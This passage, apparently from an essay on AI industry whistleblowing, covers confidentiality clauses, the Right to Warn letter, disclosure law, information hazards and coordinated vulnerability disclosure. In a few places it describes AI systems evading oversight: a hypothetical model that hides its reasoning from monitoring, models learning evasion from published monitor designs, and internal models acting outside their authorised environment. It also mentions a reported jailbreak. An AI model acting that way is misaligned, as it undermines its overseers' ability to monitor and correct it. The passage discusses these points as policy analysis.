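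Dropping the clause did not free anyone to reveal confidential facts. Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. When he and others spoke to the *New York Times* that June, he made only one specific complaint, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer suggested that the employees' agreements might explain why the charges seemed thin. Readers cannot check a former employee's claim that her old company is reckless if she is not allowed to give evidence for it.

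### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, addressed this problem in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), published on 4 June. Six of them signed anonymously. They argued that until governments oversee AI companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold those companies to account. But their confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to act, and ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal acts. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

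1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former employees may raise concerns about risks with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property have appropriate protection.
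4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories agreed that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should raise concerns through it first. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go to the public.

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented the group without charge, compared a right to warn to fire alarms in schools. People accept occasional false alarms because real fires are dangerous. A fire alarm also summons people who know how to look for a fire, so the comparison fits telling a regulator or an outside assessor better than telling a newspaper.

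The fourth principle is the most open to dispute because it doesn't specify how serious the risk must be, or who decides that the other processes have failed. If a board investigates a concern and rejects it, the employee and the board may disagree about whether the process failed. The engineers' rule would limit disclosure to serious dangers to people, and an independent organisation could judge whether the board's answer was reasonable.

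AI companies have partly met the first request. OpenAI abandoned its standard clause shortly before the letter appeared. Anthropic began removing similar terms from its severance agreements on 1 June 2024 and promised not to enforce old ones. AIWI reports that in January 2026 the AI Safety Index, an outside assessment, scored AI companies on whether they had stated that their agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, and OpenAI and Google scored 7. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

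Progress on the second request has mostly been limited to reporting channels inside the companies. OpenAI already had an anonymous telephone line for staff when the letter appeared. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest AI companies to let certain safety staff report dangers anonymously and internally. Neither measure lets employees report anonymously to an independent organisation.

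OpenAI published its policy for raising concerns in October 2024. The policy forbids retaliation and states that employees may report to government agencies. In January 2026 it was still the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, though Anthropic had promised to do the same. AIWI questions whether OpenAI's protections are legally binding and whether the people who investigate complaints are independent enough of the company's lawyers and executives.

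AIWI records no company that has accepted the fourth principle. OpenAI dismissed staff in October 2026 over information allegedly given to an outside safety organisation, which suggests that it has not accepted the principle.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Google DeepMind faced its own dispute over non-disparagement in November 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had worked on using AI to make electricity grids more efficient. She opposed Google's work for the Israeli government and the American military, and joined more than 600 colleagues in petitioning its chief executive against a contract with the Pentagon, before resigning on 20 October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stresses that she resigned over these existing contracts, not speculation about an AI catastrophe.

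Liguori's contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, but she told the BBC that she had decided to ignore the ban. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been prepared to lose her job for her activism, but that "being sued by Google is different".

Other British employees then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. On 3 November the *Washington Post* reported on their protest. According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), the newspaper had reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who feared retaliation. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) adds that the clause had no end date, and that dozens of people had joined a discussion about it on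 an internal platform. These reports are good evidence that the clause exists, but they do not show how many employees have signed it.

Google replied that it does not enforce the ban on criticism against former employees, and an executive told UK staff the same. A spokesperson also pointed to the company's internal channels for raising concerns. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes the spokesperson as saying, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility." According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google had recently stopped extending the ban beyond the end of the job in contracts for new employees, but left older contracts unchanged.

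The protesters want Google to delete the clause from those contracts too. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one of them as saying that "if it's not enforceable", then "the reason is to basically intimidate people." A less sinister explanation is that large companies seldom revise old contracts. But if Google doesn't intend to use the clause, it would lose very little by removing it.

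Promising not to enforce a clause protects people less than removing it, because a later executive could change the policy. English courts can sometimes hold a company to such a promise when someone has relied on it, so a former employee who spoke out after Google's announcement might have a defence. But she would still have to raise it in court, and people keep quiet because they fear being sued.

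Google's clause lacks the worst feature of OpenAI's, since employees accepted it as a condition of the job and Google did not threaten to take back pay they had earned. But some employees seem to have noticed it only after Liguori's interview, so their consent was poorly informed. The clause was also needlessly broad. Journalists had already reported on the military and Israeli contracts that Liguori criticised, so Google had no secret to protect by silencing her about them.

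Spider's Web fairly points out in Google's defence that criticising an employer does not make someone an impartial judge of it. An employee may misjudge a risk or lack the wider context. If she does, Google can correct her publicly and readers can compare the two accounts, which they cannot do if she never speaks.

### What the law allows employees to tell each recipient

An employee's legal protection depends on where she works, what she has found and, above all, whom she tells. This table summarises the main rules for AI developers in California, the UK and the EU.

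| Recipient | California, including US federal law | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues and the board | SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act | Protects reports of a likely danger to someone's health or safety, or of lawbreaking | Protects reports of breaches of many EU rules, including the AI Act |
| A regulator | SB 53 protects the same reports; other laws protect reports of suspected violations | Protects reports to a regulator on an official list, if she reasonably believes them substantially true | Protects reports even if she has not told the company first |
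| An outside assessor | No specific protection | Usually the same conditions as for the press | Usually the same conditions as for the press |
| The people at risk, or the press | Little protection | Protects her if going public is reasonable and she meets further conditions | Protects her if earlier reports failed, or in some urgent or hopeless cases |

Telling a manager about a danger rarely breaks a confidentiality agreement, but the manager may still retaliate. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. She may tell someone with authority over her, or another such employee with the authority to investigate or correct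 the problem. The largest companies must also give her an anonymous reporting process, update her monthly on what they have done, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter.

These sections of the Act leave out many AI developers. An engineer who discovers a danger by chance may not hold a qualifying job, and the protection does not cover contractors. Other California law protects all employees who report a suspected legal violation to a manager or a government agency, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law.

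SB 53 also protects safety staff who take the same concerns to California's Attorney General or a federal authority, and companies may not use a contract to stop them. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also gives an employee immunity under trade secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not clearly protect her from a claim that she broke her contract.

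Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, forbids anyone to impede people from telling the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In July 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke this rule. They alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards that Congress offers whistleblowers. AIWI found no public record of any direct action on the complaint. Five senators asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI had removed terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns.

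In the UK, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who make a disclosure that they reasonably believe is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. Any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure is void, so Google's clause could not lawfully stop one. The protection continues after someone leaves a job. But the official list of regulators was not designed for AI, and an AI developer may struggle to tell which regulator covers a model that evades its monitoring.

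EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Employees, contractors and former staff can report a reasonable suspicion of a breach directly to a competent authority. A confidentiality agreement cannot waive these rights. For example, an employee who knew that her company had failed to report a serious incident to the AI Office could report the failure herself.

Outside assessors have much of the technical skill that a regulator needs, but the law rarely treats them like regulators. An AI company can authorise its staff to speak to an assessor, as OpenAI did for METR and Redwood Research. If an employee does so without permission, SB 53's whistleblower sections do not protect her, and the trade secret immunity does not cover disclosures to assessors outside government. Under that immunity, she may consult her own lawyer about a suspected violation, which is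 often a safer way to find out her legal position.

An AI developer's last option is to tell journalists or the people at risk. American law offers her little protection if she does, and publicly disclosing trade secrets could lead to a lawsuit or even prosecution. UK law can protect an employee who goes to the press if doing so is reasonable in the circumstances and she is not seeking personal gain. Usually, she must also have already told her employer or a regulator, or reasonably fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. EU law protects her if she has reported to the authorities and they have not acted appropriately in time, normally three months. She can go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to fear an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

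*Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), an English case, shows how a court might weigh a disclosure about a faulty product. Two former technicians gave the *Daily Express* internal documents that cast doubt on the accuracy of a breath-testing machine police used to convict drivers of drinking offences. The manufacturer tried to stop publication, but the Court of Appeal allowed it because an inaccurate machine could lead to wrongful convictions. The newspaper did not have to show that the company had done anything wrong. The documents were much like an AI developer's test results, though the machine's threat to people's liberty was easier to establish than most AI risks are.

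### Serious dangers that break no law

Most American protections require a suspected violation of law. Wilson and colleagues report that 44 states limit an employer's freedom to dismiss people who act in the public interest, but that courts have asked whistleblowers to identify a specific statute the employer broke. The trade secret immunity and the SEC's rule also cover only reports of suspected violations. An AI developer can therefore discover that a model is seriously dangerous and have no protection for reporting it, because building or selling such a model is not yet illegal.

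The tester who found the monitoring fault is probably in this position. If she works in California, her job may well qualify under SB 53. But the danger would also have to meet the Act's threshold for a catastrophe. A fault that could kill five people would fall short of it, and she has no evidence of anything large enough.

She might have a stronger case if she relied on the company's own promises. SB 53 requires the largest companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If her company's framework committed it to withdraw any model with faulty monitoring, continuing to sell the model could violate the Act, and she could report that to the Attorney General. The OpenAI complaint made a similar argument, treating broken safety promises as a fraud on investors. Wilson and colleagues note the perverse result that, under this argument, employees of a company that had made no promises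 would have had nothing to report.

Requiring a violation has the advantage that employees, employers and judges can all look up the rule. If any danger were enough, a company could not easily predict which disclosures it had to tolerate. But some laws already protect reports of danger without creating a right to reveal everything. New York protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In the UK, the worker must reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be at risk. If a hospital relied on the monitoring, the tester might meet either standard.

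Legal protections help little if employees don't know about them. In an anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI employee had not known of any government reporting channel and believed that using one would have broken the company's confidentiality agreement. SB 53 requires companies to tell the staff it protects about their rights. Slow procedures also weaken legal protections. When the aviation whistleblower John Barnett complained of retaliation by Boeing, the federal investigation took nearly four years, and about three more years passed before he gave evidence.

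The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would address several of these problems across the United States. It would protect employees and contractors who report a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. The protection would cover reports to managers, regulators or Congress, but not to the press. Confidentiality agreements could not override these rights, and employees who suffered retaliation could sue in federal court for double their lost pay.

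The bill would protect the tester more fully than SB 53 because the danger would not have to be catastrophic. She would still have to show a substantial and specific danger, which would depend on how customers used the model. AIWI described the bill in 2026 as still moving through Congress. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

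## Withholding information to prevent harm

An AI developer who never signed a confidentiality agreement could still have a good reason not to publish what she knows, because describing a danger can help someone cause it. This is the strongest argument for secrecy, since it appeals to the safety of the same people a warning would protect:

1. Some risk information would help people cause serious harm.
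2. Nobody should spread information if doing so would cause more harm than it prevents.
3. Giving this information to these recipients would cause more harm than it prevents.
4. Therefore anyone who has the information should withhold it from them.

The argument applies equally to a company, an employee and a journalist who receives a leak. Most disagreement is about the third premise, which depends on who receives the information and how much detail they get.

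### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or potentially spreading, true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ, or a general idea. For example, a capable team that knows a nuclear bomb is possible can work out the details. Drawing attention to published facts can also make them more dangerous, because attackers would otherwise have to search through countless possibilities. A company therefore can't dismiss every worry by pointing out that the facts are already online. But Bostrom does not estimate how common these hazards are or weigh them against the benefits of openness, so calling something an information hazard does not show that it should stay secret.

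Publishing risk information about AI can do harm through misuse, faster competition or false alarm. Misuse is the most direct, because anyone who reads instructions for getting around a model's safeguards can try them.

Competition can do harm if a company announces a leap in capability and its rivals test less in their hurry to match it. Bostrom's own examples concern a company losing its lead, which is a commercial worry. Competition matters to the public only if it makes products more dangerous. News of a fault is unlikely to have that effect, because a company that learns a competitor's model evades monitoring has more reason to check its own model than to rush.

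A false alarm can make people abandon a useful product or ignore the next warning. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, but a true result can still mislead readers who don't know the test conditions. The usual remedy for a false alarm is to publish more information, not to withhold it as one would to prevent misuse.

Secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

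### Nuclear fission and GPT-2

Soon after German chemists discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium atoms can split, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a chain reaction might make a bomb possible. He asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing on the subject. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in April 1939 published its estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. That month, German scientists warned their government that nuclear explosives might be possible.

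Restraint worked better in 1940. Szilard held back a paper on building a reactor from uranium and graphite, and Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld his measurement of how few neutrons pure graphite absorbs. American journals began sending papers on fission to a committee that could delay them. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite that was probably impure and concluded that graphite would not work. The German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. German scientists might have caught the mistake if Fermi had published his measurement, though historians disagree about how much difference that would have made.

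Withholding research can also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing research on fission. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

The physicists had unusually good reasons for secrecy. Only a few groups could do the research, and the public could not have used Fermi's figure to protect itself. They also told the government about the danger when Szilard helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt in 1939.

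OpenAI faced a milder version of the problem in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible paragraphs. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it described the model publicly but released only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had released a replica.

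Critics called the delay a publicity stunt. It had few drawbacks and gave researchers time to study the smaller versions. But the lack of evident harm does not show that the delay worked, because there would have been just as little harm if the fears had been unfounded.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Software security researchers have a routine for releasing dangerous information. Google Project Zero (2019), a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, follows these steps:

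1. **Private report.** The team sends a full technical description to whoever can repair the flaw.
2. **Time limit.** The recipient has 90 days to issue a repair, called a patch, with up to 14 more if one is nearly ready.
3. **Repair.** The recipient releases the patch, and users have 30 days to install it.
4. **Publication.** The team publishes the details. If the time limit passes without a patch, it publishes them anyway.

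If attackers are already using the flaw, the limit is seven days.

The time limit matters because secrecy removes much of the pressure to make a repair. For more than a decade, Google's researchers had let software makers decide when to publish flaws. Many repairs took over six months, and some never came. Such delays are dangerous because attackers regularly find the same flaws. Of 1,927 flaws that the team handled under its current system of extensions between February 2015 and July 2025, only 60 missed the deadline. These figures come from the team that runs the policy and include no comparison group, but they suggest that the threat of publication pushes makers to repair flaws.

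Publishing an unpatched software flaw risks helping attackers. Google Project Zero responds that a typical report describes only one part of an attack, and that anyone skilled enough to complete it could usually find another flaw. This argument weakens as AI models learn to build complete attacks, because unskilled attackers can then get the missing parts from a model.

Since July 2025 the team has also announced each report of a flaw within about a week of making it. The announcement lists the product, the company or project responsible, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). Attackers gain little from this, because they already assume that complex software has flaws.

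In the invented case, repairing the monitoring fault will take eight weeks, well within 90 days. This seems to support the managers, but the procedure depends on an outsider who will publish if the repair is late. Everyone who knows about the fault works for the company, so nothing would force it to act if eight weeks became twenty.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but told the public about the danger. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar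 tools. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks.

Anthropic withheld most details of the flaws too. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched at the time of the announcement, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Anthropic described a few patched flaws, such as a 27-year-old one that let an attacker crash any computer running the OpenBSD operating system just by connecting to it. For many others it published a hash, a string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. The hash does not reveal the document, but changing even one letter of the document would produce a different hash, so when Anthropic releases the details, anyone can check that they match the hash.

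An AI company could publish a hash of a worrying test result in the same way, to prove later that it had not altered the record. The hash would not prove that the result was correct or that the company had no other worrying results.

At first, Anthropic's secrecy went too far. Its agreements barred partners from sharing their findings with other organisations. Anthropic said the partners had asked for confidentiality (Computing, *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*). Congressman Josh Gottheimer objected that a hospital with access should be able to warn smaller hospitals that used similar software. Preventing misuse did not justify the restriction, because one hospital can warn another privately. In May, Anthropic changed the agreements (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, 2026). Partners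 may now tell other companies' security teams, regulators, volunteers who maintain software, the press and the public, provided they follow responsible disclosure norms.

The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* notes a remaining complaint that a few dozen organisations get a head start over everyone else. Giving everyone access would have meant giving it to attackers too, but the choice of partners still favoured large companies.

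Some critics accused Anthropic of raising a false alarm, as the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* reports. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and partly supported Anthropic. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in turning known flaws into attacks. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear, because Anthropic's partners had also begun spending much more on looking for them. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software. The alarm was therefore justified, but readers could not have told from the number of flaws alone how much the model had improved.

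The restriction did not last long. Anthropic wrote in its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such models safely. Eighteen days later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with new safeguards.

Finding software flaws has become much easier than repairing them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in freely available software and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Yet for flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the time limit before publication from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Shorter limits make sense if attackers will soon find the same flaws with their own models. If they won't, the main effect may be to publish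 flaws before volunteers have had time to repair them.

### Dangers that nobody can repair

Coordinated disclosure suits some weaknesses in AI models. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually block a particular jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

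Blocking one jailbreak does not stop people from finding another. The AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the trouble that followed a jailbreak report in June 2026. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5 that gave users information they could use in a cyberattack, and Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the matter with White House officials and the Treasury secretary. The next day, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline.

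Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but many experts say no known technique can provide them. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other companies' models could do the same things. The White House later dropped its restrictions. A private report to a government can therefore also do harm if officials have no agreed method for judging how serious a weakness is. Anthropic and the government were reportedly working on such a method within a week.

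Coordinated disclosure ends with publication, which can do lasting damage when no fix exists. Publishing a jailbreak that works on every model would give attackers a method that developers could not patch. When the disclosure deadline expires, the company could still have to withdraw the model, restrict who uses it, or tell customers about the weakness, while sharing the method only with people working on defences. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposed that AI companies tell one another about significant risks in this way.

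Some dangers do not involve an attacker. For example, if an unreleased model hides its reasoning from the staff who monitor it, keeping this from the public does not make the model any safer. The technical details may still be sensitive, because a model could learn how to evade its monitoring from published descriptions of it. That is a reason to withhold the design of the monitoring, but not to withhold the fact that the model evades it.

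### Models that companies use internally

Charnock and colleagues' proposal for reporting on models that companies use internally shows how to separate sensitive details from the rest. It covers models used for work such as AI research, testing and producing training data, including models the public can also use.

| Category | What a company might disclose | Risks of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
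| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones | Reveals strategy; may push rivals to speed up |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, and how long they work without human direction | Reveals working methods; attracts criticism |
| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the models and tests its safeguards | Shows attackers where the safeguards are weak |
| Governance | Which uses are forbidden, and how staff report incidents | Embarrasses companies with poor procedures |

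Only the risk to safeguards, and perhaps the pressure on rivals, is a safety reason for secrecy. The other risks are mostly to a company's business or reputation. Even among safety mitigations, Charnock and colleagues distinguish the training that shapes a model's behaviour, which companies can usually describe without revealing a weakness, from the specific systems that catch violations.

They also worry that companies may examine themselves less closely if they must publish what they find, much as Kipnis argues that patients will hide their plans from doctors who might report them. This concern is a better reason for reporting confidentially to a regulator than for not reporting at all.

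Companies would update their public summaries and confidential reports every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues would start with four disclosures:

- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and how it would respond
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones
- what safeguards it uses
- what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews

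The scheme's weakness is that outsiders may be unable to check the reports. Charnock and colleagues point to one remedy, which is to let outsiders examine the models. For a risk report METR published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine the strongest models they were using internally.

### The invented case in numbers

Suppose the monitoring fault has a 2% chance of causing serious harm during the eight weeks if the tester's company says nothing. A general warning not to rely on the monitoring would halve that risk to 1%, but would also prompt some attackers to look for the fault, adding 0.2 percentage points. Publishing the full technical detail, including the conditions that trigger the fault, would also halve the risk to 1%, but misuse would add 3 percentage points. The total risk is 2% for silence, 1.2% for the warning and 4% for full detail, so the warning is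 safest.

If the risk under silence is *p*, and disclosure removes a fraction *r* of that risk but adds a risk *m* from misuse, the total risk with disclosure is *p*(1 − *r*) + *m*. Disclosure is safer than silence when *m* is less than *rp*. In this example, *rp* is 1%, so the warning would still be safer even if it caused four times as much misuse as expected. Other assumptions give different answers.

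| Assumption | Silence | General warning | Full detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 2% | **1.2%** | 4% |
| The fault is less dangerous, and silence leaves a 0.3% risk | **0.3%** | 0.35% | 3.15% |
| The fault is more dangerous, and silence leaves a 10% risk | 10% | **5.2%** | 8% |
| Customers can do little, so disclosure removes only 5% of the risk | **2%** | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| Attackers already know the method, so disclosure adds no misuse | 2% | **1%** | **1%** |

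The totals also give every serious harm equal weight. If an attack would do ten times as much damage as an accident, the warning's extra 0.2% should count as 2%. That brings its weighted total to 3% and makes silence the better choice. But the company has options besides these three. If the risk is spread evenly over the eight weeks, withdrawing the model after one week would reduce it to 0.25%, though customers could no longer use the model.

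It matters who estimates the risk. The company loses sales if it warns people, while its customers suffer most of the harm if it doesn't. Even honest managers may find it easy to believe that the risk of serious harm is 0.3% instead of 2%, and the lower estimate alone makes silence look right. They would rarely learn from experience that they were wrong, because at a true risk of 2%, no serious harm follows from silence 98 times in 100.

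The company has the best data on how customers use the model, so outsiders cannot simply replace its estimates with their own. An outside assessor with access to that data could check the company's estimates before it decides. The tester should not rely on her own guess either, since someone who has found a fault may overestimate its importance.

### Hiding details and hiding a danger

Preventing harm can justify withholding technical details, until the problem is fixed, from people who might misuse them or would probably leak them. It rarely justifies hiding that a danger exists, because attackers usually learn much less from a general warning than from a method. The exception is when knowing that a danger exists would help someone create it, as with the possibility of a fission bomb in 1939. Even then, preventing harm is no reason to hide the danger from a regulator who can keep it secret.

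In a letter of 2 September 2026, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released logs of several cybersecurity incidents or answered a question about how often its internally used models had acted outside their authorised environment in the past year. Attackers might learn from the logs how to break into a system, so Anthropic could have a safety reason to withhold or redact them. But attackers would learn almost nothing from a count of how often models had left their authorised environment, so a refusal to give one would need some other justification, such as the difficulty of counting reliably.

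Individual employees have a further reason to be careful with details. In "The Unilateralist's Curse" (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg point out that when any member of a group can act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits is likely to act. Suppose ten employees know the method of an attack, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes it is about 40%. An employee who wants to publish a method should therefore first ask others who know about it what they think, and take their objections seriously.

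The risk of helping attackers is a much weaker reason against reporting a flaw confidentially to a regulator than against publishing it, since the regulator can keep the method of attack secret. A tester who finds a fault in a model's monitoring could give a regulator the exact conditions that trigger it, while customers need to know only that the monitoring can fail. Once the developer has repaired every copy of the model, attackers can no longer exploit the fault, and the developer needs a different reason to keep those conditions secret.

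## Loyalty to the employer and the decision to speak

A company may still appeal to its employees' loyalty when neither safety nor a valid promise justifies silence. A loyal employee looks after the company's interests even when her contract doesn't require it. Whistleblowing seems disloyal, and Sissela Bok counted a breach of loyalty among its defining features, along with dissent and accusation. But the breach is wrong only if employees owe the company loyalty.

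### Whether employees owe a company loyalty

Ronald Duska argued in "Whistleblowing and Employee Loyalty" (1985) that they do not:

1. People owe loyalty only in relationships where each side makes sacrifices for the other without expecting a reward, as in families and friendships.
2. A company exists to make money, and hires people for that purpose.
3. Employment is therefore an exchange of work for pay, not a relationship of mutual sacrifice.
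4. Therefore employees owe the company no loyalty.

On this view, a whistleblower has no loyalty to betray. Duska also worried that talk of loyalty helps companies exploit people by asking for sacrifices the company will not return. A tester who gives up her weekends for "the team" may still lose her job in the next round of cuts. The argument does not cancel her contract, so she would still owe competent work and any confidentiality she validly promised.

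In a 1992 paper with the same title, Robert Larmer denied that loyalty has to be mutual. A mother can be loyal to a son who does nothing for her, and perhaps an employee can be loyal to a firm that would drop her. Larmer then argued that loyalty does not require silence anyway:

1. Being loyal to someone means acting in what one has good reason to think are their best interests.
2. Acting immorally is not in anyone's best interests.
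3. Therefore reporting an employer's wrongdoing can be loyal, and may be more loyal than ignoring it.

The premise about immorality is easier to accept for a person than for a company. Someone who stops a friend from driving home drunk may save him from a lifetime of guilt. A company feels no guilt, and a fault it hides successfully may never harm it. In the invented case, the company plans to repair the monitoring in eight weeks, so a report that loses it several large contracts before then is not obviously in its interests. Larmer could reply that companies get caught more often than managers expect, but they will not be caught for every fault.

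Duska's argument has a gap too, because some owners keep their staff on through a bad year at their own expense, and loyalty seems a fitting response to that. The people in a company can also deserve loyalty even if the company cannot. The tester's colleagues may have told her about their doubts and mistakes, and many of them may hold shares that would lose value in a scandal, so she has reason to leave their names out of a report and to avoid exaggeration. But they could not fairly ask her to leave strangers in danger to protect the share price.

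Loyalty therefore helps an employee decide how to speak more than whether to speak. A loyal employee gives her managers a fair chance to act and listens to their answer before she takes her concern to anyone else.

### Companies with a public mission

Duska's description of a firm that exists to make money does not match what some AI companies say about themselves. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's business took the same legal form in 2025. People who joined either company because of these aims may feel more loyal to the aims than to the current management.

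In "Whistle Blowing and Rational Loyalty" (2004), Wim Vandekerckhove and Ronald Commers argued that employees should be loyal to an organisation's publicly stated mission, values and code of conduct. On this view, an employee who reports managers for departing from these is acting loyally.

Mission statements are often too vague to settle who has departed from them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. In the letter they complained that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The board may have been right, since the charter puts humanity first and does not guarantee the company's survival. The employees could answer that the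 mission needed a working company. They also had a lot of money at stake, which makes it hard to tell whether they acted out of loyalty to the mission, loyalty to Altman or financial interest.

Outsiders can rarely hold a company to its mission in court. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, and some AI developers own that much.

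A mission can also become an argument for silence:

1. Advanced AI will be safer if the most responsible company builds it first.
2. This company is the most responsible one.
3. Revealing its faults would help less responsible rivals to overtake it.
4. Therefore employees who care about safety should keep its faults secret.

Jacob Coxon described something like this reasoning when he resigned from Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he wrote that staff there understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly. People at several companies can believe this at once, and most of them must be wrong. Outsiders could find out which company is the most responsible by comparing how each one's safeguards perform, but employees who accept the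 argument would keep that information secret. The argument also doesn't justify hiding a fault from a regulator, who will not tell competitors about it.

### Two theories of when to speak

If loyalty does not require silence, an employee still needs to know when she may go outside the company and when she must. Richard De George's textbook *Business Ethics*, first published in 1982, contains the best-known answer. He thought that an employee may do so if she meets three conditions:

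1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. She has reported the threat to her immediate superior and made her moral concern clear.
3. Her superior has done nothing effective, and she has tried the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

She has a duty to do so only if she meets two more:

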